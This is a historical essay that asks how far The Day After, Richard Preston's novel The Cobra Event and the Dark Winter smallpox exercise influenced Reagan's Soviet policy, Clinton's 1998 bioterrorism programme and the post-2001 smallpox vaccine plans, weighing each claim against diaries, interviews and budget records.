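The argument that the film had a deeper influence depends on three claims: that it shook Reagan, that his policy towards the Soviet Union then changed, and that the film helped change it. Reagan's diary confirms the first, but the other two are harder to establish.

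The best-known account of a turn in policy is *The Reagan Reversal*, by the political scientist Beth Fischer. According to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, Fischer argues that the administration completely reversed its Soviet policy within ten weeks. On 31 October 1983 Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, described the Soviet Union as the greatest possible threat to American and global security. In a televised address on 16 January 1984, Reagan made a point of stressing the two countries' common interests. Fischer gives more weight to a NATO exercise that November than to the film, which she treats as one of the experiences that prepared Reagan to take the exercise's dangers seriously.

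Craig's *'The Day After'* (2023) makes a stronger case for the film's influence. He argues that Reagan had long been a nuclear abolitionist, that his staff hid this for political reasons, and that the events of that autumn, including the screening, produced a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. This is a more careful claim than saying that the film changed Reagan's mind. If Craig is right, the film reinforced a belief Reagan already held, and it might have given him a sense of urgency about acting on it.

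There is good evidence that he did hold it. On 31 March 1982, Reagan said he intended to reduce stocks of nuclear weapons dramatically, according to a news report in a packet that the Congressional Reference Division compiled for legislators. The promise was partly tactical, because he was trying to stem support for a freeze at the time. But before he saw the film, his negotiators had already proposed deep cuts, and in March 1983 he had announced a missile defence programme that he hoped would make nuclear missiles useless.

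Historians also dispute how sharp the reversal was. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* argues that Reagan was "more multi-sided" than Fischer suggests and was getting conflicting advice well before the autumn. Shultz came to see him on 10 March 1983 with a prepared case for a new approach to Moscow, but found the room full of National Security Council hard-liners. Two days earlier Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", in a speech the hard-liners liked and Shultz did not. On this account, the January address showed that one side had prevailed in an argument already under way.

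Reagan's tone changed more than his weapons policy. The Pershing deployment went ahead after the broadcast, and the superpowers took more than a year to return to arms talks. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. The address also came at the start of an election year, when Reagan, who had been accused of recklessness, had reason to sound conciliatory regardless of the film. Still, his diary shows that by mid-November he was privately looking for a way to reassure Moscow, which is hard to explain as campaigning alone.

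### What else happened that autumn

Even if Reagan's policy did turn, real events had his attention as well as *The Day After*. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Craig counts this among the crises that led to the reversal, but the immediate effect was the opposite. Reagan called the attack an act of barbarism, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Able Archer at 35* (2018) describes his anti-Soviet rhetoric as escalating afterwards. The shooting may have made him worry more about mistakes by nervous officers, but it does not by itself explain a softer tone.

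On 18 November Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General Vessey briefed Reagan on the full American plan for responding to a nuclear attack. In his diary Reagan called it a "most sobering experience" and noted that the military chiefs had been working on the plan for two years, since he asked for it in October 1981. The film therefore did not prompt the briefing. But in a passage of his memoirs that Craig quotes, Reagan wrote that the sequence of events in the briefing paralleled that in "the ABC movie". The film may have helped him picture what the generals were describing, but nobody can say how he would have reacted to the briefing without it.

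Able Archer 83, the NATO exercise that Fischer emphasises, ended a week before the briefing. It rehearsed procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real attack. The most disputed question about that autumn is how close this came to war. According to the History News Network, the president's intelligence advisory board later found that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", whereas a CIA review in 1984 played down the danger. One critic called the literature on the war scare "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". Craig's statement that the Soviets were "seconds away from launching World War III" goes well beyond the board's finding.

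Historians also need to know when Reagan learned of the Soviet reaction. In a 2009 interview cited by the National Security Archive, 26 years after the events, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said the Soviet reaction was on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November and that they discussed it several times. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) also quotes McFarlane on Reagan's response to a report from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. McFarlane said it bothered Reagan that the Soviets would seriously entertain "the very idea" that he might strike first.

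The diary entry of 18 November is the best piece of evidence, because Reagan wrote about nearly all of this on the same day. He recorded a talk with Shultz about opening new channels to Moscow. He thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them, without being soft, that nobody in Washington intended to attack. A few lines later he dismissed the film as propaganda, then described the war-plan briefing. If *The Day After* had changed how he thought about the Soviet Union, this would have been a natural place to say so, but he did not connect the two. He did not mention Able Archer, so the entry does not prove Fischer's explanation either.

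All this suggests that the film much more likely reinforced Reagan's views than changed them. He already feared nuclear war and wanted fewer weapons. The film upset him and gave him images that he still remembered when he wrote his memoirs. It could also have made him more receptive to Shultz, though no document from the time links the film to a decision. If ABC had never made the film, Reagan would still have received the briefing he had requested in 1981, and Shultz would still have been urging him to talk to Moscow. Reagan would very probably still have given something like the January address.

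### The 1987 treaty and the telegram

Meyer now makes the boldest claims for his film in an essay, *Twelve Words That Changed My Life*. He recalls that the morning after the broadcast, journalists told him surveys had found that it changed nobody's mind. But he writes that the president's mind "had been blown". By his account, Reagan had come to power believing that a nuclear war could be won, recorded his shock in his diary, and eventually flew to Iceland to meet the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

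The summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986 ended without an agreement. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in Washington in December 1987, more than four years after the screening at Camp David. The treaty required both countries to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they had eliminated 2,692 by 1991.

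The treaty's central idea was also older than the film. In November 1981, Reagan had proposed removing this kind of missile from Europe. The address that Hopkins drafted for him in 1983 even included a complaint that the Soviets had refused. The Soviet position changed most between then and 1987. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and the following January he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The National Security Archive (2016) found that many American officials derided the proposal as propaganda but Reagan welcomed it, and that his support helped prepare the way for Reykjavik and the treaty. His dislike of nuclear weapons therefore mattered. If the film strengthened that dislike, it made some contribution to the treaty, but no one has found a way to measure how much.

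Historians disagree about what led to the treaty, and the film's role is a minor part of that debate. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes the conventional view that Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviets to negotiate, which Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders have denied. Wittner gives much of the credit to the anti-nuclear movement. In *'Can anybody hear us?'* (Brunet and Fryers, 2023), an interview for the film's fortieth anniversary, the historian Brunet thinks it is an exaggeration to credit the film with altering the Cold War's course, but he counts it among the many factors that encouraged Reagan's shift.

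Meyer has grown more confident with time. Far Out's *The TV movie that changed the course of the Cold War* quotes him in 2023 as having "come to believe" that the film may have helped to prevent a nuclear war. JoBlo's *Did 1983's The Day After prevent a nuclear war?* includes a longer version of his remarks, in which he cites Reagan's biographer as saying that the only time he saw Reagan "flip out" was after the film. If Meyer means Edmund Morris, the authorised biographer, Morris did not take up that role until 1985, so he must have learned of the reaction from papers or interviews rather than witnessed it.

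After negotiating with Gorbachev, Reagan supposedly sent Meyer a telegram saying that the film had played a part in the result. Meyer called the telegram a myth in a 2010 interview and said that the sentiment came from a friend's letter. He doesn't mention the telegram in his essay, although it would have been the best proof he could offer of the film's influence.

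## The Cobra Event and Clinton's bioterrorism programme of 1998

President Bill Clinton said on the record, while still in office, that Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* had influenced how he saw the threat of bioterrorism. The thriller, about a germ attack on New York, came out in October 1997, and Clinton heard of it that December. Within a year he had signed a new counterterrorism directive, and Congress had funded the first national stockpile of medicines to protect civilians against biological weapons.

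### Preston and his advisers

Preston was already well known for *The Hot Zone*, a nonfiction bestseller about the Ebola virus. His novel opens with a student who falls ill in a Manhattan art class, chews off her lips and dies within minutes. A young pathologist from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) looks for the cause, a virus that a deranged scientist has designed and is testing on the city. According to MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998), the virus combines smallpox, the common cold and a fast-multiplying insect virus with a genetic defect that makes people mutilate themselves.

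Preston had expert help. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006), a history of Clinton's policy, reports that Richard Danzig, under secretary of the Navy until 1997, helped him gain access inside the government and made literary suggestions. William Patrick, who had made germ weapons for the United States before President Nixon banned them, advised him quietly. So did Frank Young, who had run emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service.

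Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist and government adviser who had been warning officials about germ weapons for years, reportedly advised Preston to change his original story from anthrax to an engineered virus, although the virus was less plausible. Scientists later ridiculed this feature of the novel. Lederberg also reportedly suggested that the killer should die of his own virus, to deter imitators. Both reports of his advice come from an account hosted by the University of Pittsburgh, which relies on books published in 2001 and 2006.

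Like Willis Ware, who advised the writers of *WarGames*, these specialists had also been giving their warning outside fiction. Lederberg had called for a special issue of the medical journal *JAMA* on biological weapons, and it came out in August 1997, two months before the novel. In it, he, Danzig and others argued for much larger defences against germ attacks.

### Clinton's question

Wright quotes Clinton's account in his memoirs of how he came to read *The Cobra Event*. At a private gathering in Hilton Head, South Carolina, in late December 1997, Clinton asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether terrorists could re-engineer a virus, for example by combining smallpox with another deadly virus. Venter said it was possible and urged him to read the novel. By his account, Clinton was thinking about the novel's central idea before he had heard of the book. However, he published the memoirs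 in 2004, and the plot may have influenced how he remembered his question.

After a White House meeting on another subject, Clinton asked John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, to speak with him privately in the Oval Office. Clinton said he had recently read *The Cobra Event* and asked whether a terrorist could start an unstoppable plague with a designer germ. Liptak, in *Pathogen induced collapse*, quotes this scene from *Germs*, a 2001 book by three New York Times reporters. According to Wright, Hamre replied that the scenario was "theoretically plausible". Broad and Miller (1998) reported in *The New York Times* that, according to Clinton's aides, he had also ordered intelligence experts to assess the novel's credibility and had urged Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, to read it.

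The evidence for all this is better than the evidence for Reagan's question about *WarGames*, which was apparently not published until eight years later. The story about Clinton was already public three weeks before he announced his programme, when a newspaper cartoon, *Ted Rall for May 01, 1998* (Rall, 1998), showed him finding the book "far more frightening than the memo" and allocating $370 million to fight germ weapons.

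Clinton gave his own account in an interview on 21 January 1999, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999). Asked what had first interested him in the subject, he listed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the Oklahoma City bombing and the size of the Soviet weapons programmes. He mentioned novels only after these. He said he had found *The Cobra Event* interesting, especially because Preston's stated sources seemed "fairly credible". He also remembered a thriller about terrorists who shut down telephone networks, but not its title. A president explaining a budget might well play down a novel's influence, but most of the events he listed happened before the book was published.

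### The exercise of March 1998

That spring, Richard Clarke, who handled counterterrorism on the National Security Council staff, wanted more money for defence against germ attacks. Wright recounts that the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, told Clarke to frighten the Cabinet first, because departments that didn't care about the subject would divert the money to their own projects.

Clarke organised a secret tabletop exercise for about 40 senior officials, including Cabinet members. William Haseltine, another genetic engineer, invented the virus for the scenario. Its symptoms resembled those of smallpox, so the government would vaccinate people against smallpox while the victims died of an incurable haemorrhagic fever. As the fictional virus spread through California and the Southwest, Clarke demanded that each department head explain what he or she would do. Nobody knew who was responsible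 for identifying the germ or imposing a quarantine. The participants did not discuss whether anyone could make such a virus.

Haseltine's virus resembles Preston's, but Haseltine could have found the idea elsewhere. In February 1998 Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons programme who had defected in 1992, told American journalists that Moscow had been working on smallpox hybrids. Clarke did not get the idea of holding an exercise from the novel. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Richard Clarke* (1998), he told reporters that the government had run a similar exercise in each of the last four or five years, and that the previous year's had dealt with a cyberattack. He placed the germ exercise in April, but Wright and the *New York Times* reporters place it in March.

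### The roundtable of 10 April

A few weeks later Clinton questioned specialists himself. The White House's *Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons* (1998), issued that morning, names seven outside experts:

- Joshua Lederberg, Frank Young and Craig Venter
- Thomas Monath, a vice president of the vaccine company OraVax
- Lucille Shapiro, a geneticist at Stanford University
- Jerome Hauer, New York City's head of emergency management
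- Barbara Rosenberg, an arms-control specialist at the Federation of American Scientists

The officials on the list included Hamre, Berger, the director of central intelligence, the attorney general and the secretaries of defense and health. According to the caption of the National Library of Medicine's photograph *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998), which names all seven experts, Defense Secretary William Cohen and Attorney General Janet Reno attended only part of the session.

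Clinton asked the experts whether a germ attack like the one in the novel was plausible, and they said it was. But Lederberg and Young had advised Preston, Venter had recommended the book, and Clarke's staff had consulted all three about whom to invite. Clinton was therefore checking the novel's premise with people who had helped bring it to his attention, and Wright finds that they agreed almost completely. Shapiro warned of engineered germs, Monath said the country lacked vaccines, and Venter wanted federal money for sequencing the genomes of dangerous microbes, his own field. Only Rosenberg argued for strengthening the treaty that bans biological weapons.

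It is unclear how much was decided at the meeting. The president's press secretary, Mike McCurry, told reporters that day that it was not meant for making decisions and had produced no specific plan, according to the White House transcript (1998). Steven Simon, one of Clarke's aides, later told Wright that he thought Clinton "had already made up his mind" about the threat.

The experts sent Clinton a report on 6 May. Young had first suggested spending about $100 million a year, but Lederberg held out for at least five times as much. They eventually proposed almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a stockpile of drugs and vaccines, with enough smallpox vaccine for up to 40 million people. An anonymous White House official told Broad and Miller that the panel had merely encouraged the administration to do what it was already considering.

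### The directives, the budget and the stockpile

Clinton signed two directives on 21 May 1998 and announced them the next day to graduating midshipmen at the Naval Academy. Presidential Decision Directive 62 reorganised counterterrorism and created the post of national coordinator, which went to Clarke. Presidential Decision Directive 63 dealt with attacks on computer networks, power grids and other infrastructure.

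OODA Loop's *TRC Bookstores Recommends* repeats a Washington rumour that the novel helped prompt both directives. The rumour is very unlikely to be true of the second. Clinton (1998), in *Commencement Address at the United States Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland*, credited the infrastructure plan to a commission led by a retired general, Tom Marsh, which had consulted hundreds of companies in 1997. The forgotten thriller about telephone networks is more likely to have influenced that directive, if any novel did.

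The biological programme had four parts: faster detection of outbreaks, training and equipment for local emergency services, a civilian stockpile, and research on new drugs and vaccines. On 8 June 1998, Clinton asked Congress for an extra $294 million for the coming fiscal year (White House, *President Requests Additional Funding for Protection Against Biological and Chemical Terrorism*, 1998). Of this, $190 million was for equipment, training and planning, $94 million for the stockpile and disease surveillance, and $10 million for research at the National Institutes of Health.

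Congress approved most of the money. On 21 October 1998, exactly a year after the novel's publication, Clinton signed a budget that included about $51 million for the stockpile, according to Time. The CDC ran it as the National Pharmaceutical Stockpile, which later became the Strategic National Stockpile. By Wright's figures, the health department's spending on defence against bioterrorism rose from $15.9 million in fiscal 1998 to $173.1 million in fiscal 1999, and Congress provided $278 million for fiscal 2000.

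The plan for the stockpile changed before Clinton asked for the money. The health department had found that no company could soon make the vaccines for civilians, so officials disclosed on 8 June that they would buy antibiotics and leave out vaccines for the time being. Antibiotics work against anthrax and other bacteria but don't kill viruses. The first national stockpile would therefore have been almost useless against the virus in *The Cobra Event*.

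### What the government had already done

Clinton cannot have read the published novel before late October 1997, and by his own account he first heard of it in late December. A reference work from ABC-CLIO nevertheless suggests that his orders on terrorism from 1994 onwards may have been based partly on his reading of it. He had already taken several large steps by the end of 1997.

- In April 1996 Clinton signed an anti-terrorism law that tightened control of dangerous germs.
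- Later that year Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar-Domenici amendment, which authorised $42.6 million to train and equip local and national teams for attacks with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- In October 1997 a Pentagon advisory panel that included Lederberg recommended an extra $1 billion for chemical and biological defence.
- In November 1997 the Pentagon awarded a ten-year, $322 million contract to develop and stockpile 18 vaccines for the armed forces.
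- On 15 December 1997 Cohen announced that all 2.4 million American troops would be vaccinated against anthrax.

The first two steps followed the March 1995 attack in which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. The cult had also tried and failed to use anthrax. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar held hearings on the case, and their staff concluded that a similar attack on the United States was a matter of "when" rather than "if". Also in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq disclosed that its germ-weapons programme had been much larger than it had previously admitted.

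Any of several other events around the time Clinton was reading the novel might have prompted him to call in experts. In December 1997 Russian scientists reported that they had engineered a form of anthrax resistant to their own vaccine. That winter a confrontation with Iraq over weapons inspections brought the United States close to air strikes. In February 1998 Alibek made his claims, and the authorities in Nevada arrested Larry Wayne Harris, who had once obtained plague bacteria under false pretences. He had with him what turned out to be anthrax vaccine.

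This makes it hard to accept the strongest version of the story, that the novel did more than military prodding to spark Clinton's interest, which the Texas Observer (2001) found in *Germs*. The 1998 programme was new in stockpiling medicines for civilians and in giving public health agencies and civilian biologists a large part in national security. But the civilian stockpile extended an idea that the Pentagon was already funding, and Lederberg had proposed the wider role for biologists in 1995.

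The speed of the decision is the best evidence that the novel helped trigger it. Broad and Miller found that officials developed the stockpile plan in record time, whereas initiatives of that size usually take months or years of argument. Clinton's personal interest probably explains much of the haste, and his aides said the novel was one reason for that interest. Even without the novel, Clarke would have been looking for money. In December 1998 an Institute of Medicine committee, which had begun its work before Clinton read the book, recommended stockpiling vaccines against anthrax and smallpox. The request for a civilian stockpile might then have reached Congress in early 1999, about eight months later than it did.

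### Did a fanciful virus distort priorities?

C. J. Peters, a leading expert on dangerous viruses at the CDC, told MIT Technology Review that there was "no way in hell" the novel's engineered virus would work. Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist at Rockefeller University, agreed, and said that those who promoted the threat were "making a living out of scaring people". Salon (1997) had reported that experts found Preston's scenario highly realistic, but they were mainly discussing an attack with a natural germ such as anthrax, not an engineered virus.

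The magazine's larger argument was that the government should spend its $300 million on better vaccines for common diseases rather than on medicines that it might never use. Tuberculosis killed 3 million people in 1997, malaria perhaps 2.7 million, and measles more than 800,000 young children a year. Peters estimated that Ebola and similar viruses killed around 6,000 people a year, though he thought the number might be ten times higher.

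Others suspected Monath of self-interest. His struggling company, OraVax, hoped to make smallpox vaccine for the government, and its share price rose 25 percent on the day Clinton announced the stockpile. Monath says he told the president about this interest, but none of the other roundtable participants Broad and Miller interviewed could remember him doing so. Venter said the panel would have recommended a stockpile without Monath.

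The administration replied that the programme would be useful even if no attack came. According to the White House's *Preparedness for a Biological Weapons Attack* (1998), better disease surveillance would also help doctors respond to natural outbreaks. The CDC first prepared the stockpile in case computer failures at the start of 2000 disrupted medical supplies, and two decades later the stockpile supplied equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Clinton told Miller and Broad that if nothing had happened in 20 years and critics called him a kook, he would be "the happiest man on Earth".

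This reply is sound on preparedness, but it does not address the magazine's point about tuberculosis and malaria, since a stockpile of antibiotics in the United States did nothing for most of the people dying of them. Still, there is little reason to think Congress would have spent the money on those diseases if Clinton had never read the book. The engineered virus also affected the budget less than the critics implied. It may have encouraged Clinton's enthusiasm for genome research, but most of the money went to training, detection and antibiotics.

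Paul Pillar, then deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, raised the more serious objection that concentrating on germ attacks drew money and attention away from preparing for more likely methods, such as bombs. He did not dismiss the possibility of a germ attack, but he told Wright that when agencies rehearsed for a terrorist attack, "it was always a chemical or biological exercise". Congress's auditors had complained in 1997 that the spending was not based on a sound assessment of what terrorists were likely to do.

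The publicity may also have given terrorists ideas. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, discussed chemical and biological weapons in a letter that a reporter later found on an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul. He wrote that his group had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make.

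## Dark Winter and the use of invented crises as rehearsal

John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary whom Clinton had questioned about *The Cobra Event*, left the Pentagon in 2000 to run the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. There he proposed an exercise in which former senior officials would manage a germ attack. The exercise, called Dark Winter, took place at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. Its admirers credit it with the government's decision to buy smallpox vaccine for the whole country.

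Players in a tabletop exercise, unlike a film's audience, have to make decisions and then face whatever consequences the organisers choose. Reagan and Clinton each responded to a thriller by asking whether such a thing could really happen. Someone playing the president in an exercise has to decide within the hour who gets the vaccine, and may find that he has no idea, an experience that is hard to dismiss. But the organisers invent the facts as freely as a novelist does, and participants can come away believing that they have tested the country's defences when they have only tested how they behave under someone else's assumptions.

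### Three meetings in December

Four organisations sponsored the exercise. According to *Dark Winter*, a summary by the Center for Health Security, which succeeded one of the sponsors, the exercise's main authors were Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby, from a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, and Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier, from ANSER, a non-profit research company that works for the government. The Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, in Oklahoma City, paid for the exercise.

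Twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. James Woolsey, a former director of central intelligence, played the director again, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Lakoff explains in *Unprepared*, a history of health emergencies, that the organisers wanted players whose conclusions current officials would believe. But they were not a sceptical group. Nunn had held the hearings on the Tokyo subway attack, and Jerome Hauer, who played the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, had been at Clinton's roundtable in 1998. Even the mock press corps included Judith Miller, who had interviewed Clinton about germ weapons.

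The script survives as the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001). It opens on the evening of 9 December 2002. The council is meeting to discuss Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border when the health secretary reports smallpox in Oklahoma City. Laboratories have confirmed 20 cases, and doctors suspect another 30 across Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. The disease no longer exists in nature, so somebody must have released it. It kills at least 30 percent of those infected, no treatment exists, and the country has 12 million doses of vaccine. Keating wants to promise a dose to all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours.

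The players did not yet know the size of the attack. In the scenario, terrorists had infected 3,000 people by releasing the virus in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta around 1 December, according to *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (CIDRAP News, 2002), which summarises the organisers' paper.

O'Toole, playing a deputy health secretary, offered the council three ways to use the vaccine. The smallest plan was to vaccinate only patients' contacts and essential workers and hold some doses for the armed forces, which would leave 8.9 million. The largest was to vaccinate the three cities and send a share to every state, which would leave 1.4 million. The council chose something close to the smallest plan, but at its next meeting, on 15 December in the scenario, it learned that only 1.25 million doses remained. According to the briefing,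 political pressure had grown with the number of cases, so the three states attacked had received a million doses each and 12 others half a million each.

By then there were 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 people had died. A riot at a vaccination site in Philadelphia had killed two more. The secretary of state was in hospital, and a deputy had taken his place. The players learned that the governor of Texas had closed the border with Oklahoma. They argued about whether the president should take control of the National Guard from the governors, and Keating told them that he and his colleagues would not let Washington "make our states leper colonies".

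At the last meeting, on 22 December, the count was 16,000 cases in 25 states and 10 other countries. 1,000 people had died, 200 of them from the vaccine. The vaccine had run out, and American factories needed at least four more weeks to make any. A chart projected 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by 6 February. Then newspapers received anonymous letters demanding that American forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf, and the exercise ended.

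In *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) say they worked the players' decisions into the scenario as far as possible. Lakoff writes more bluntly that "there was in fact no possible decision that could avert disaster". The vaccine supply supports his view, since it disappeared between meetings even though the players were careful with it. The players learned a good deal about the gaps in their knowledge, but they could not have learned which policy works, because no policy could succeed in the scenario.

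### Ten people per patient

The projection of 3 million cases depends mostly on the designers' assumption that each patient would infect ten other people. If nothing interrupts the spread, each generation of cases is ten times as large as the one before, so generation *n* contains 3,000 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ cases. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001), which the CDC published a few months after the exercise, used a rate of three in its model. The table applies both rates to the same 3,000 initial infections, with the exercise's interval of 17 days between generations.

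| End of generation | New cases at 10 per patient | New cases at 3 per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 January | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| 20 January | 300,000 | 27,000 |
| 6 February | 3,000,000 | 81,000 |
| Total | 3,333,000 | 120,000 |

If a third of the patients die, as in the exercise, the deaths fall from about 1.1 million to 40,000.

The lower rate mainly delays the epidemic. Without intervention, an epidemic with three infections per patient would still reach almost 3.3 million cases, but at the end of March rather than on 6 February. In the script, American companies were due to produce 12 million doses a month from late January. By the end of March the government would have had more than 20 million new doses, and it would presumably have been using them.

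According to Lakoff, Dark Winter's designers examined 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and based their figure of ten infections per patient on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. They chose that figure because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely rate. Most of the outbreaks listed in a review by Meltzer and colleagues averaged fewer than two infections per patient, whereas the Yugoslav outbreak averaged between 8 and 11. Almost half of its 175 patients caught the disease in hospital, and one man infected 38 people, probably a record.

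In Yugoslavia, eleven early patients infected 140 people, about 13 each, but those 140 infected only 23 more. By then the authorities knew what they were facing, and they isolated patients and vaccinated 18 million people. The real outbreak therefore grew sharply for one generation of infection and then collapsed, while the projection in Dark Winter repeated the sharp growth three times. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006), an article in a journal of medical anthropology, adds that the exercise's designers used the outbreak's epidemiology but ignored the social conditions in which it had developed.

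Later work does not support the figure as an average. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945 and found that the first patients typically infected two people each. The median was 12 where the disease spread mainly in hospitals and one where it spread mainly outside them. Michael Lane, who once ran the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, objected in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that people with smallpox become infectious only once they have symptoms, and by then most feel too ill to leave their beds. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate them effectively.

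The organisers could defend their figures, which CIDRAP News reports "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models". The health experts told the council that they expected to contain the epidemic. The 3 million cases were a worst case, in which no more vaccine arrived and systematic containment proved impossible, and the numbers were described in the script as "highly speculative". The organisers could also point out that most Americans in 2001 had no immunity, unlike Europeans in the 1960s. Meltzer and colleagues conceded that the disease might now spread faster than before. The exercise's transmission rate of ten also falls just inside a published range. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* cites earlier estimates from 4.52 to 10.1.

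A rate of ten is defensible for the first weeks of an unnoticed attack, particularly if patients are in crowded hospitals, but it is a poor guide to the following two months. Reports of the exercise omitted these qualifications. Even a sceptical article in Scientific American described it as predicting up to a million deaths. For Atlantic Storm, a smallpox exercise that O'Toole's group helped to run in 2005, the designers used a rate of between one and three. One of them told Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* that even with conservative estimates "it's a big enough problem as it is".

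### Congress and the vice president

A month after the exercise, on 23 July 2001, Nunn told a House hearing that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Before showing a video, Hamre warned the committee that it was unpleasant and reminded the chairman that it was a simulation. The chairman said afterwards, "I felt like I've been in the middle of a movie." His staff had told him, when he asked, that the government never got the simulated epidemic under control.

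The testimony had little immediate effect. Relatively few people heard about Dark Winter that summer, and most of them were not very alarmed, according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school. After the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, which O'Toole and others gave him that month. Tom Ridge, the new homeland security adviser, and congressional leaders also received briefings. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later referred to the exercise several times, according to Scientific American.

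There is little doubt that decision-makers saw this story, but Cheney was already looking for something like it. In May 2001, before the exercise, President George W. Bush had made him responsible for preparing the country for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Cheney asked for the briefing soon after the World Trade Center was destroyed.

### Vaccine, anthrax letters and the plan of December 2002

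A Pitt Med profile of O'Toole, written after her move to Pittsburgh, reports that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of Cheney's briefing. That may be true of an internal decision, but the health department did not sign its main contract, for 155 million doses, until 28 November. The CDC had already ordered 40 million doses from Acambis, the successor to Thomas Monath's company OraVax, and the script of Dark Winter mentions that contract. By March 2002 Acambis was under contract to make 209 million doses.

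The anthrax letters came between the briefing and the main contract. Doctors diagnosed the first case in Florida on 4 October 2001, and the letters eventually killed five people and sickened 17. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* argues that they moved bioterrorism from narrow policy circles into constant news coverage. The health department's budget for bioterrorism rose from about $300 million in fiscal 2001 to about $3 billion the following year. Dark Winter had been available to Congress since July but had not led to a comparable increase.

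The anthrax letters do not account for the attention given to smallpox, since anthrax, unlike smallpox, does not spread from person to person. The strongest case for Dark Winter's influence is that it had given Cheney and Rumsfeld a detailed picture of a smallpox attack. But according to Lakoff, government biodefence experts had agreed unanimously at a meeting in 1999 that smallpox was the main biological threat to address. Donald Henderson, who had led the worldwide eradication of smallpox and founded the Hopkins centre, was one of the best-known advocates of that view. In November 2001 the health department put him in charge of its new preparedness office, and Hauer succeeded him in 2002. With those two men in the government, smallpox would hardly have been forgotten even without any exercise about it.

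The size of the vaccine order hints more strongly at Dark Winter's influence. Meltzer and colleagues calculated that about 40 million doses should be enough to stop an outbreak, which was what the CDC had already ordered. They warned that a much larger stockpile might tempt officials into mass vaccination, which would cause side effects, and take money from other preparations. But they also foresaw "enormous public demand" in an outbreak. In Dark Winter, the news that most people cannot get the vaccine leads to riots and closed borders. A dose for everyone removes that problem, whether or not epidemiologists think it necessary. However, officials could have drawn a similar lesson from the anthrax letters, when thousands of people who had been nowhere near them sought antibiotics.

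Judging by the dates, I think the spending would probably not have happened without the anthrax letters and 11 September, at least not on that scale or in that year. The exercise probably helped the White House settle on smallpox a few weeks or months sooner.

On 13 December 2002 Bush announced a smallpox vaccination plan. The armed forces would vaccinate about 500,000 troops, and health workers and emergency crews could volunteer. Scientific American gives the overall target as 10.5 million people, in phases. The plan followed Nunn's advice to Congress that the people who would respond to an attack needed to be vaccinated before it happened. But the administration was also preparing to invade Iraq, which it suspected of keeping smallpox, and that seems a more pressing reason for the plan than an exercise held 18 months earlier.

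About 40,000 civilians volunteered, less than 0.4 percent of the target. Senior officials who had watched the tapes could order vaccine, but they could not make most health workers fear smallpox enough to take it. Nobody had seen a case for a quarter of a century, and the vaccine could occasionally kill. Many hospitals declined to take part. Early in 2003 some volunteers developed inflammation of the heart, and Congress did not agree until April to compensate people harmed by the vaccine. American forces then found no smallpox in Iraq. The final number was close to what Lane had recommended all along, which was to vaccinate a core group of around 40,000 and keep the rest of the vaccine for the contacts of actual patients.

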